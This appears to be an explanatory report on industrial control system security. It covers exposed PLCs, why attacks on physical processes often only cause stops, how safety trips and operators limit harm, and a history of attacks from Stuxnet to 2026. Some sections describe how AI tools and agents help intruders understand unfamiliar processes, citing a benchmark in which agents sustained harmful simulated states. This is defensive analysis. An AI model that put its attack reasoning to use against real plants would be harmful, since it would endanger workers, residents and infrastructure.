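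Warning the owners is difficult because about 70% of the addresses Censys found are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records often name only the telephone company. Even a correctly addressed warning may not help. Mladenov and colleagues wrote to four industrial plants in Germany about exposed controllers, and 90 days later none had replied and the controllers were still online. A large energy company in northern Europe did reply, confirming that it had exposed a device by accident, and the problem was dealt with.

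### Who is watching the network

Estimates of how many plants monitor their operational technology (OT) networks differ widely. In Christopher's survey, 49% of respondents had detection designed for OT, but only 13% could trace an intrusion from the first entry to its effects on the equipment. Dragos found adequate monitoring in 46% of its assessments. It estimates, however, that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have any monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026).

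The difference makes sense if organisations that answer security surveys or hire Dragos care more about security than others do. But Dragos sells monitoring, and its worldwide figure covers many networks it has never seen, which makes it the weakest of the three estimates. Dragos's own cases are better evidence, and 30% of those in 2025 began when operating staff noticed something odd, without a security alert.

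The newest SANS survey suggests that industrial security got worse in 2026. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the largest one-year jump in incidents that SANS has recorded. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) puts the increase at 1.7 times and adds that detection has slowed. Some of the rise could come from a different mix of respondents. An organisation without monitoring can report only the incidents it happens to notice, so the true rate could be higher than any of these surveys suggests.

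### Why weaknesses last for years

Umbelino writes that industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, which means many controllers are older than the threats they now face. Modbus, one of the most common industrial protocols, dates from 1979, and its standard form cannot check who sent a command. Secure versions of most protocols now exist, but few plants use them, partly because they can require new hardware. Siemens added encryption and sender checks to newer controllers in 2014, but the update doesn't work on an older series that many plants still run.

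Software flaws can also go unfixed for years. Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 internet-exposed controllers of one model with a serious flaw that had been public for more than seven years, since January 2018. They suggest that owners want to avoid downtime and worry that updates will disrupt a working process, though they did not ask the owners. Controllers left open to the internet are probably among the worst maintained, so the average plant may keep its software more up to date.

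Lost production helps explain why plants delay updates. If a line makes 600 phones an hour, stopping it for two hours to install and test an update loses 1,200 phones. Waiting for the yearly maintenance stop avoids that loss, but a flaw that becomes public at a random time then stays unpatched for six months on average, even if the update is ready the same day.

Dragos reports that 25% of the security advisories it reviewed in 2025 offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk. It judged that only 3% of the flaws needed immediate action and that 27% were not worth fixing. Waiting to fix a flaw is therefore often reasonable, as long as outsiders can't reach the controller in the meantime.

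For a long time, owners who left controllers exposed mostly avoided harm. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) tracked more than 10,000 connected industrial devices for four years to learn why the large attacks that experts had predicted hadn't happened. They found that the devices stayed online and unpatched while their number grew. Attackers have since shown more interest. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in August 2026 US agencies warned of attacks on Siemens controllers.

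### What gets in an outsider's way

In a well-segmented network, an intruder has to break through several boundaries, which gives staff more chances to notice. SANS writes that intrusions in such networks were slower, "louder" and easier to manage than similar ones on flat networks, where every device can contact every other and attackers moved quickly from entry to impact.

A one-way link uses hardware that can only send data out of the plant, so someone who breaks into the receiving computer can read tank pressures but can't change them. The owner can't change them over that link either, so it is unsuitable for a plant with a distant control room.

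Differences between plants also slow intruders down. Two bottling lines may use different makes of PLC, different protocols and programs written by different engineers, so an intruder who gets into one still has to work out a method for the other. This protection is weaker where one contractor has installed the same equipment, with the same passwords, at twenty sites. Umbelino points out that more than 500 hardware vendors use the same type of control software, so a single flaw in it can affect many brands.

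Some controllers have no network connection. An old press, for example, may have a PLC that a technician can reprogram only by plugging in a laptop beside it. Software outside the plant can reach that PLC only through an infected laptop or with help from someone on site.

An exposed device isn't necessarily easy to take over. Between March and July 2025, a group with a record of preparing attacks on power grids scanned industrial devices in the United States, but Dragos found no evidence that the group broke into any of them.

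### A large car maker and a small supplier

A large car maker might have thousands of controllers, a security team that monitors the network around the clock, and strict separation between the networks in the body shop, the paint shop and the offices. Hundreds of outside firms also service its robots, presses and conveyors. A small supplier that stamps brackets for the same cars might have ten machines, one router shared by the office and the workshop, and a part-time IT contractor who has never worked on industrial controllers.

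Suppose the car maker has 300 remote connections, each with a 1% chance of being badly secured, and the supplier has three, each with a 10% chance. The chance of at least one badly secured connection is then 95% for the car maker (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and 27% for the supplier (1 − 0.9³). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company can take much more care over each connection and still be more likely to have a badly secured one.

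The equipment that a weak connection leads to matters just as much. At the car maker, it may lead to a single robot cell with monitored borders. At the supplier, it may lead to all ten machines, and the press operator may be the first to notice an intrusion. The supplier's older presses may be out of reach because nobody ever connected them. The car maker also depends on the supplier's brackets, so an intruder could delay car production without reaching any of the car maker's controllers.

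### Cloud services and AI tools

Many newer controllers can send data directly to a cloud service, which may analyse vibration to predict when a bearing will fail. The plant opens this link from the inside, so internet scans generally miss it and the counts of exposed controllers leave it out. An intruder who takes over the cloud account can observe the line, and may also be able to disturb it if the service can send settings back.

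In Christopher's survey, 17% of respondents reported no cloud use. The question covered business IT as well as OT, so the other 83% include companies that keep only office data in the cloud. Just 13% had fully integrated cloud services into their monitoring.

AI tools add connections in a similar way. An assistant that answers questions about yesterday's output needs read access to the production database, and one that adjusts set points or loads PLC programs needs write access. If the model runs in an outside data centre, plant data has to travel there, and the assistant's account becomes another set of credentials to protect. Censys (2026) found that the amount of AI infrastructure exposed on the internet grew by 63% in nine months, but that figure covers AI systems of all kinds, and probably few of them are related to factories. AI also does not always need an outside link, and Yokogawa's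 learned controllers work without one.

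## Whether reaching a controller gives control of the process

An outsider who gets through one of these connections can often make a PLC carry out commands, but the equipment's response also depends on physics, the rest of the control program and the people on site. *Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, 2015), a paper on simulated attacks on a chemical plant, distinguishes breaking into a system from breaking it.

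### A heated tank

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres of water. Ten litres a minute flow in at 20°C and ten flow out, and an electric heater supplies up to 42 kilowatts. A PLC adjusts the heater to hold a set point of 60°C. A high-temperature trip with no connection to the PLC cuts the heater's power at 75°C.

If the water is well mixed and no heat escapes through the walls, the heat balance is:

*mc* × (change in *T* per second) = *P* − *wc*(*T* − *T*₀)

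Here *m* is the mass of water in the tank (1,000 kg), *w* is the flow (a sixth of a kilogram per second) and *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (4.2 kilojoules). *P* is the heater's power in kilowatts, and *T* and *T*₀ are the temperatures in the tank and at the inlet. The left side is the heat that builds up in the tank, and the right side is the heater's output minus the heat that leaves with the flow.

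The temperature settles where the right side is zero:

final temperature = *T*₀ + *P* ÷ (*wc*) = 20 + *P* ÷ 0.7

Holding the water at 60°C takes 28 kilowatts. At full power the water would settle at 80°C, so whether the set point is 90°C or 900°C, the PLC turns the heater fully on and the water slowly approaches 80°C.

The volume determines how slowly. After *t* minutes the temperature is:

*T* = final temperature − (final temperature − starting temperature) × e^(−*t*/100)

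The 100 in the formula is the number of minutes the flow takes to replace the tank's volume. From 60°C at full power, the water warms by 0.2 degrees a minute at first and takes 139 minutes to reach 75°C, where the trip cuts the power. Other tanks with the same flow and the same trip would behave differently:

| Tank and heater | Final temperature at full power, without the trip | Time from 60°C to the trip |
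|---|---|---|
| 1,000 litres, 42 kW | 80°C | 139 minutes |
| 500 litres, 42 kW | 80°C | 69 minutes |
| 2,000 litres, 42 kW | 80°C | 277 minutes |
| 1,000 litres, 35 kW | 70°C | Never gets there |
| 1,000 litres, 84 kW | Boiling | 21 minutes |

A smaller heater slows the heating and lowers the highest temperature the water can reach, whereas a larger volume of water only slows the heating. With the 35-kilowatt heater installed, software cannot heat the flowing water past 70°C, though the tank takes longer to warm up each morning.

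These limits hold only while the water flows. If the flow stopped with the 42-kilowatt heater at full power, the temperature would rise by 0.6 degrees a minute and reach the trip temperature in 25 minutes. Without a trip, the water would eventually boil. Engineers add a separate trip partly because a limit that depends on normal flow can fail when the flow stops.

The high-temperature trip protects the tank better than the product. If the product spoils above 70°C, a set point of 72°C ruins it without reaching the trip. The trip also doesn't prevent the water from cooling to 50°C, which takes 29 minutes with the heater off.

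### What each barrier blocks

In a real plant, other barriers can keep a command from producing the intended result. The table gives a judgement of how each barrier affects the six kinds of remote control.

| Barrier | Mainly blocks | Does little to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled signals | Targeted disturbance, damage, operating, repurposing | Stopping |
| Plant-specific programs | Damage, operating or repurposing with a method from another plant | Observing, stopping |
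| Interacting loops | Lasting disturbance, operating, repurposing | Observing, stopping |
| Missing measurements | Operating, repurposing, some observing | Stopping, crude disturbance |
| Independent safety system | Damage | Observing, stopping, disturbance within its limits |
| Mechanical relief | Damage from excess pressure | The other five kinds |
| Operators | Long disturbance, slow damage, operating, repurposing | Observing, short stops |

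None of these barriers reliably blocks stopping, and several make a stop more likely.

### Signals and programs that differ from plant to plant

A PLC identifies a signal by an address, such as a location in its memory. Engineers can attach a readable name like "Valve 2", but don't always. Someone who finds the number 60 at an unnamed address can't tell whether it is a temperature, a tank level or the percentage by which a valve is open.

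Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), introduced the term "process comprehension" for understanding which parts of a system deliver its service safely and how they do it. They built a small test plant with a PLC, an operator screen, remote monitoring and a historian (a database of past readings). No single device gave a complete picture of the process. The control program could be hard to interpret, because the copy in the PLC may lack the titles and comments its engineers wrote. Matching addresses to equipment was among the most time-consuming parts of the work, even though the test plant was far smaller than a real one.

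Differences between plants slow intruders down and also limit how much of what they know about one plant's process applies to another. Krotofil writes that ten chemical engineers asked to design a talcum powder plant might produce ten very different processes. Even with identical chemistry, they could choose different pumps, which would change the pipes, the tanks and then the control loops. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Cary and Cebul (2020) make the same point about factories that make identical goods. They report that past intruders spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting.

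Plants differ from one another more than their components do. Cary and Cebul cite an estimate that ten companies held 67% of the global factory automation market in 2019. Experience with one maker's PLC therefore carries over to many sites, but knowing what its outputs do at one site often doesn't help at another.

### Loops that interact and measurements that don't exist

Suppose the hot water from the tank goes to a mixer, where a second loop adds cold water at 20°C to hold the mixture at 50°C. With the tank at 60°C, cold water makes up 25% of the mixture. If an intruder raises the tank to 70°C to overheat the product, the second loop adds more cold water. The mixture stays at 50°C but is now 40% cold water, so the intruder has diluted the product instead of heating it. More liquid also leaves the mixer and may overfill the next tank.

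Krotofil's simulated plant, which makes a chemical used in paints and adhesives, has 26 adjustable variables and 43 measurements. Small changes to two of the seven adjustable variables in the reactor section pushed the process to its limits within minutes or a few hours. An intruder who tried to use either variable to cause a lasting, subtle effect would probably have caused a shutdown. A controller may also behave differently outside the range engineers tuned it for, so a small test change does not always predict the effect of a larger one.

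Controlling a process also requires knowing its state. Krotofil's reactor had no analyser at its exit to measure how much product it was making, because analysers are expensive and plants buy them only where they have a strong reason. An intruder would have had to estimate the amount from other readings. On the lemonade line, staff might check the taste by drinking a sample, and the result reaches a network only if someone types it in.

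*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents access to real PLCs running simulated processes. In matched runs, more detailed readings raised the share of relevant changes that led to the harmful goal from 44% to 64%. Read-only access can therefore help someone who later gains write access.

### Safety systems and relief valves

Krotofil thinks that an attacker who overheated a tank without detailed knowledge of the plant would probably only set off the emergency shutdown and the pressure relief valves. In the conference talk *What You Always Wanted and Now Can*, Krotofil and Larsen (2015) argue more generally that an attack does limited damage if the attacker can't steer the process to the desired outcome. Many attempts at damage only cause a safety system to stop the process, which also alerts the staff.

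Intruders have caused such stops by accident. Cary and Cebul describe Havex, malicious software that can gather information about industrial networks. It was reportedly discovered in 2014 after it triggered an emergency shutdown at a plant. A coding error in Triton, the malware used in a 2017 attack on a Saudi plant's safety system, caused a shutdown before the intruders could do physical damage.

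Safety systems do much less against a disturbance that stays within their limits. In one of Krotofil's 12-hour simulations, an attack cost the plant about $11,400 in lost product without crossing any operating limit. At that rate, an undetected disturbance would cost around $700,000 a month. Krotofil had a working model of the whole plant, which an intruder would usually lack. Letting the simulated attacker exceed operating limits nearly doubled the loss from some attacks, but the interlocks sometimes shut the process down.

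A safety system can also miss a harmful combination of values that are each acceptable alone, or act too late to prevent damage. If it shares a network with the ordinary controls, an intruder may be able to change it too.

A mechanical relief valve has no such connection and opens when the pressure pushes hard enough against a spring. If the flow through the heated tank stopped and the trip failed, the water would start to boil after a little over an hour. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes about 2,260 kilojoules, so the 42-kilowatt heater could produce at most 67 kilograms of steam an hour. A relief valve that can release 100 kilograms an hour would keep the pressure down whatever program the PLC ran.

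This protection works only if the valve is the right size and in working order. A badly maintained valve may stick, and one that opens may release product that the plant can't recover. But an intruder can't disable the valve over a network, and may not know it is there if the control system has no record of it.

### Operators who notice

An intruder can't erase the physical effects of an attack, such as an overflowing tank, the way they can delete log files. Green and colleagues argue that to keep a physical change going, an intruder usually has to hide it from the operators as well. In their test plant, that would have meant showing false readings on both the local screen and the remote monitoring station. Those readings also have to look right when an operator changes something, so hiding a disturbance takes more process knowledge than causing one.

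Operators can often limit the harm before they know its cause. If a product is impure, for example, they may purify it again. Operators of the heated tank have more than two hours to notice the temperature rising from 60°C to 75°C.

*Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, a December 2025 advisory from the FBI, CISA and NSA, provides the best evidence on intruders with little process knowledge. The hacktivists reached operator screens and changed settings, but they frequently misunderstood the processes and could not predict the effects. Most often, operators temporarily lost their view of the process and had to manage it by hand. Some attacks caused physical damage, though none had injured anyone. The groups also exaggerated their successes, so their videos are poor evidence of how much control they had.

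Manual operation can keep a plant running for a while, but many plants can't sustain it. *New report urges stronger OT security...* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Some equipment can't be run by hand at all. A person can watch a thermometer and switch a heater on and off, but can't open and close the valves of a fast bottle filler at the right moments. An attack that operators contain in the first hour can therefore still lead to a long stoppage.

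### Why good product takes more knowledge than a stop

Suppose the lemonade line has 20 settings, each with ten possible values, only two of which give saleable bottles. Picking a random value for one setting has an 80% chance of spoiling the product, but someone who picks all 20 at random has about one chance in 95 trillion of making good lemonade.

An intruder who reaches a PLC does not have to work out the settings from scratch, because it already holds the owner's working values. If the intruder leaves the recipe alone, the line may run well until something changes. When a batch of syrup arrives sweeter than usual or a valve starts to leak, someone has to recognise the problem and know which setting to adjust.

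Damaging a process usually takes less knowledge than running it, because a single weakness may be enough, but the intruder has to find that weakness. Even engineers who know how to run a process well may not know what will break it. Krotofil describes a group who, when asked how they would attack a cookie factory, all suggested variations on adding too much salt. At a real food factory, the damage came from clogged pipes that workers had to replace.

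### The 2020 prediction about machine learning

Cary and Cebul predicted that machine learning would "make the good attackers better" without improving the operations of less sophisticated ones. They expected the main benefit to be a model of the target plant, which an intruder could train on data from the plant's historian and use to rehearse an attack, reducing failures.

Some of the evidence comes from an experiment with a small water treatment plant built for research. Researchers trained a model on the plant's past readings and found 27 simulated attacks that overflowed a tank. Further tests showed that the attacks also worked on the real equipment. However, the test plant lacked the offline mechanical protection that might have prevented damage at a working site.

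Cary and Cebul argued that less skilled attackers would gain little from a model, because they would still have to get the data out, write software for the plant's protocols and place that software on the right part of the network. Training the model would also take specialist skills. They concluded that only states already able to attack industrial systems would benefit.

That view was reasonable for models trained on data from a single plant. But a language model already has general knowledge of chemistry, control engineering and programming, and asking it a question takes little expertise. It supplies some of the skill that machine learning required in 2020.

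### Stolen documents and capable AI

The knowledge barrier may be falling because of the information intruders now take. Help Net Security, citing a Dragos report, says that in 2025 several state-aligned groups collected configuration and alarm files and mapped control loops. Such files can name the signals and list their limits, which removes much of the difficulty Green and colleagues described. Dragos says adversaries are now working out how to manipulate physical processes.

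The attacks on Siemens controllers in 2026 follow a similar pattern. The US agencies' advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), warns that the activity could disrupt processes, cause safety incidents and damage equipment. According to TechInformed, the intruders are using read access to map their targets and prepare for later changes. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, says they use AI-assisted tools to write scripts for the controllers, but that the activity has mostly been reconnaissance, development and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. The mapping suggests that the intruders are still held back by a lack of process knowledge and expect to overcome it.

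Security specialists interviewed in Alspach (2026), *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, say AI is dramatically lowering the barriers to attacks on specialised OT. Their industry profits from concern about such attacks, but laboratory results support their claim. Zhou and colleagues' agents worked out enough about unfamiliar PLCs to sustain a harmful simulated state in 75 of 240 runs. The paper describes attackers' lack of such knowledge as "eroding friction" rather than a durable defence.

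The laboratory agents had advantages that an intruder might lack. They received a plain description of the process and could take up to 100 actions, with no operators to notice or respond. In another 62 runs, the agents changed a relevant value but failed to sustain the harmful state.

Stolen documents can also be wrong or incomplete. Krotofil found that one flow in her simulated plant controlled the pressure in a different part of the process from the one the documentation named. Real plants change over the years, and the drawings don't always show every change. An attacker may have to measure some details on the running process, such as how long a disturbance takes to travel along a pipe. If the attacker makes small changes to measure them, staff may notice.

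CSET's prediction now looks too optimistic about less skilled attackers, at least for stopping and disturbing plants. The groups in the December 2025 advisory could already change settings but lacked an understanding of the process, and a language model that explained an operator screen would help with that. Skilled groups probably still have a large advantage in causing precise damage, since they can steal better documents, rehearse on real equipment and wait for months. AI helps with the decisions involved in operating a plant to specification, but it does not add a missing sensor or physically take a sample.

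AI also weakens some barriers much more than others. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of finding the commands that would overheat a vessel, and AI raises that to 90%. With no other protection, the chance of damage rises from 10% to 90%. If the vessel has a hardwired trip that works 99 times in 100, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. AI multiplies the risk by nine in both cases, but the trip keeps it below 1%. This assumes that knowing more about the process does not help the intruder defeat the trip, which is reasonable for a separate circuit but not for a safety system on the same network as the PLC.

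## Cyberattacks that changed a physical process

Most intrusions into industrial companies never change how a machine behaves. The known exceptions are few enough to examine one at a time, and they show how well physics, safety equipment and alert staff limit an intruder at a working plant. The evidence needs some care because attackers tend to exaggerate what they did, owners tend to play it down, and many technical accounts come from companies that sell protection. This section excludes ransomware that stopped factories only through their office systems.

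### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms, which reactors and weapons need, from the heavier ones. The software made the machines run at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

The security company Symantec found a version of Stuxnet from 2007 and signs that work on it began in 2005, so the preparation probably took years. Its developers needed detailed knowledge of a plant that few outsiders had seen. No government has admitted responsibility, although journalists citing unnamed officials have traced the operation to the United States and Israel.

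In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran took about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges out of service. International inspectors' counts show the drop, and Iran's president at the time acknowledged that software had caused problems with some of the machines. But this type of centrifuge often broke anyway, so Stuxnet may not account for all 1,000. Even if it does, it disabled only about 11% of the machines. The plant had spares and could isolate failing centrifuges, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Even so, Stuxnet is the clearest case of a hidden disturbance that lasted long enough to cause damage.

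### A German blast furnace

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described an attack on a steelworks in its 2014 annual report. Intruders entered through the office network and moved on to the production network. Parts of the control system and then whole systems failed more and more often, until staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way. The BSI called the damage to the plant massive.

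A blast furnace is a tall shaft in which hot air burns coke and melts iron ore. It runs day and night for years, with liquid iron at about 1,500°C at the bottom and water cooling its walls. To stop one safely, operators drain the iron and slag and gradually reduce the air. If the air stops suddenly, slag can run back into the air nozzles, and after a long stop the iron can solidify inside the furnace. The BSI did not say which parts of the furnace broke.

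If its controls failed, a bottling line would probably just stop, wasting some half-filled bottles. A blast furnace cannot quickly reach a harmless state, so an attack that only stops its controls can cause damage. The German attack may have happened this way. The BSI rated the intruders' technical skills as very advanced and credited them with detailed knowledge of industrial controls and production processes. That expertise would fit either deliberate damage or spies who broke something by accident. Specialists at SANS who analysed the BSI's account soon afterwards pointed out that it did not settle whether the damage was deliberate.

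The BSI's account of the steelworks attack is only a few lines long. It doesn't name the company or give a date, a cost or the length of the preparation, and no owner has publicly confirmed it. The BSI is a credible source that a cyberattack badly damaged a steelworks, but its account is much weaker evidence for the common claim that hackers can destroy a blast furnace whenever they choose.

### Khouzestan Steel

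The other steel case has a named victim and a video, but its most dramatic part depends on the attackers' own account. On 27 June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steel companies. One of them, the state-owned Khouzestan Steel, said it had halted production because of a cyberattack, according to The Iran Primer. The other two reported no disruption, according to SecureWorld (2022).

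The group also said that it had caused a serious fire. Its video appears to be security camera footage. BBC's *Predatory Sparrow* describes workers leaving part of the plant, a machine starting to spew molten steel, and people then pouring water on the fire with hoses. *Cyberattack Forces Iran Steel Company to Halt Production* (Debre, 2022) reports that the chief executive replied that there was no damage that would affect supplies to customers.

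| Claim about Khouzestan Steel | Who makes it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack halted production | The attackers and the company | None needed for the halt itself |
| A machine spilled molten steel and a fire followed | The attackers | Their own video appears to show it |
| The attackers' commands caused the spill | Only the attackers | None |
| The attackers took care not to hurt anyone | Only the attackers | The video shows workers leaving first |
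| The damage was small | The company | Employees' accounts, with a different explanation |

The company credited its security measures and quick response for the limited damage. Awen Collective's *Predatory Sparrow Hacker Group claim Iranian Steel Cyber Attack*, a security supplier's blog post, cites sources inside the companies who told the news site IranWire that electricity restrictions had already shut down the production lines. Both explanations could be partly true, since a large steelworks may have one line running while others stand idle. If the power cuts did limit the damage, the same attack could have done much more on an ordinary working day.

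SCADAfence, another security supplier, used the time stamps in the video to estimate that a catastrophic failure followed within 12 minutes of the first loss of control. It identified the equipment as a vacuum unit that removes dissolved gases from a ladle of molten steel. If that is right, the spill was limited to the contents of one ladle, often a hundred tonnes or more. A spill that size can wreck equipment and kill people nearby, but it doesn't leave a blast furnace full of cooling iron. Both the timing and the identification of the machine depend on footage that the attackers selected.

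There is no public estimate of how long the preparation took. IranWire reports that the group had also claimed an attack in October 2021 that brought down the fuel card system at petrol stations across Iran, so it had some record of causing disruption. CCDCOE's *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, lists a report that Israel's defence minister ordered an inquiry after television reports hinted at the Israeli military's involvement. A state's resources would make the attackers' account more plausible, but the hints are not proof of Israeli involvement.

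On this evidence, the attackers stopped production at one company and may have damaged a machine. They did not make any steel.

### Triton and the safety system

In June 2017 a safety system shut down part of a petrochemical complex at Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Staff blamed an equipment fault and restarted the plant. When the system shut down the plant again in August, investigators found malicious software in the safety controllers. The security company FireEye, which named the software Triton, reported that the intruders had been in the plant's networks for almost a year before they reached the safety system.

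The intruders probably wanted to be able to disable the protection, so that a later attack on the process could cause damage. They stopped the plant twice, apparently by mistake. The safety controllers detected a fault in their own operation and put the process into its safe state, as designed. This design limits what a careless intruder can do, because many programming errors lead to a shutdown.

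A US indictment made public in 2022 charged an employee of a Russian state research institute and attributed both shutdowns to the intrusion. The evidence for the shutdowns is therefore strong, but the plan to cause damage is inferred from what the intruders were trying to control.

### Power and heat in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders took control of switching equipment at three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. They had been in the companies' networks for at least six months. Staff restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Later accounts of the attack are not always reliable. For example, ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* says it affected 250,000 people and mistakenly calls it Stuxnet.

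A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. It affected only one substation, but this time the software could send the switching commands automatically. Dragos later argued that the intruders had also tried to leave equipment without protection while staff restored the power. This could have caused lasting damage, but the attempt failed. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included both outages.

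The third Ukrainian case cut off heat to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv for nearly two days of freezing weather in January 2024. Controllers were reporting false measurements, and the system sent out cold water. Dragos, which published the case with information from a Ukrainian government centre, dated the first access to April 2023 but did not name a culprit.

The length of such an outage matters because buildings cool slowly. Suppose a concrete block starts at 20°C, the air outside is at −5°C, and the difference shrinks by the factor e^(−*t*/50) after *t* hours. After six hours without heat the rooms are still at 17°C, so residents might hardly notice an outage that staff repair by then. After 48 hours the rooms are below 5°C.

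### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, cyberattacks in Poland hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson.

The intruders damaged control devices at the farms' substations, so grid operators could no longer contact or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska found that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation, but that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the power system at the time.

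At the large heat plant, security software blocked a program that would have destroyed data across the network, and customers kept their heat. Suspicious activity there dated back to March 2025, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same intruders were responsible for all of it. The attackers also used the program against the manufacturer, which CERT Polska considers a target of opportunity. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's findings on the farms give that statement little support, and the program blocked at the large plant was built to destroy data.

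The attack that did change a heating process remained secret until August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a smaller plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. Intruders reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator managed. They explored the plant's network between 18 and 25 December, then stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system and locked staff out of them.

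The intruders were active in the network from about 5:30 to 10:10 on the morning of the attack. Staff began repairs at around 7:30 and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The intruders also tried to reach some of the motor drives and failed, most likely because they had not explored the plant thoroughly enough in their eleven days of preparation.

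The evidence for these effects is unusually good because investigators had access to the sites and the damaged devices, but they disagree about who carried out the attacks. CERT Polska linked the main attacks to a group that others associate with Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different group with moderate confidence. According to The Record, the main attacks were formally attributed to the FSB in July 2026. CERT Polska does not say in its second report who attacked the smaller plant.

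### US controllers in 2026

Iranian-affiliated intruders have disrupted PLCs in the United States since at least March 2026. The victims include local governments, water utilities and energy organisations, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI and six other agencies, updated in July. The intruders altered control programs and the data on operators' screens. In a few cases this disrupted operations and cost the victims money, but the agencies do not say how much.

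At one site, the altered program kept the parts that ran the process but added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. The FBI also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operators. These functions were in the PLC program, and altering it would not have disabled a hardwired trip. The advisory does not report that the process then caused damage.

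It is unclear how long the group prepared. The FBI connects some of the internet addresses the group used to activity from January 2025, 14 months before the first known disruption, but the group could have used them for other targets. An Iranian group compromised at least 75 devices in a similar campaign that began in November 2023.

The largest wave hit water utilities in late July. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents in at least seven states from 27 July, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) gives a higher number from unnamed sources, who said officials suspected Iran. The FBI does not name a culprit in its notice, and this wave has not been proven to be part of the Iranian campaign.

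In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, workers found that a pump had stopped, took the water plant offline and drew on stored water. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that they restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump by hand. *OT Experts Call For More Controls* (ASIS International) gives 90 minutes and adds that the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days. In Plymouth, a larger Minnesota city, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer stations and switched to manual operation.

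The effects were worse elsewhere, where CISA reports that the attacks led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives the agency's count of more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that intruders targeted in July. The country has more than 150,000 water and wastewater treatment systems, so even 150 targets would be only 0.1%. The attacks were widespread because the intruders looked for exposed equipment anywhere and needed little knowledge of any one town's water system.

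### Stops are common and nobody has made a product

| Attack | Physical result | Preparation | Kind of remote control | What limited the harm | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, until 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges taken out of service | Probably years | Disturb, damage | Spare machines; isolation of failures | Strong on the software, indirect on the amount of damage |
| German steelworks, reported 2014 | Uncontrolled furnace shutdown, massive damage | Unknown | Damage, perhaps unintended | Unknown | One short official account |
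| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | At least six months | Stop | Switching by hand | Strong |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | Unclear | Stop | Switching by hand; attackers' errors | Strong on the outage, inferred on the aim of damage |
| Triton, 2017 | Two plant shutdowns | About a year | Stop, by accident | Safety controllers' safe state | Strong on the stops, inferred on the aim |
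| Khouzestan Steel, 2022 | Production halted; fire on the attackers' word | Unknown | Stop; damage on the attackers' word | Disputed: quick response or power cuts | Company confirms only the halt |
| Lviv, 2024 | Over 600 buildings without heat for nearly two days | Nine months | Disturb | Repairs by staff | Fairly good, mainly one security company |
| Poland, 2025 | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | 11 days at that plant | Stop; damage to control devices | Backups and fast repairs | Strong |
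| US controllers, from March 2026 | Disrupted operations; safe limits overridden at one site | Unclear | Disturb, stop | Not reported | Official, but without named victims or costs |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Pumps stopped, pressure lost, some flooding | Unknown, probably short | Stop, disturb | Manual operation; stored water | Strong on effects, culprit not officially named |

Seven of the ten attacks in the table included a stoppage. Preparation took from days to years, depending on what the attackers wanted to do and not just on how fast they had become. Stuxnet's developers wanted to do hidden damage to particular machines, so they had to learn how those machines fail. The intruders at the small Polish plant only had to find its controllers and turn them off.

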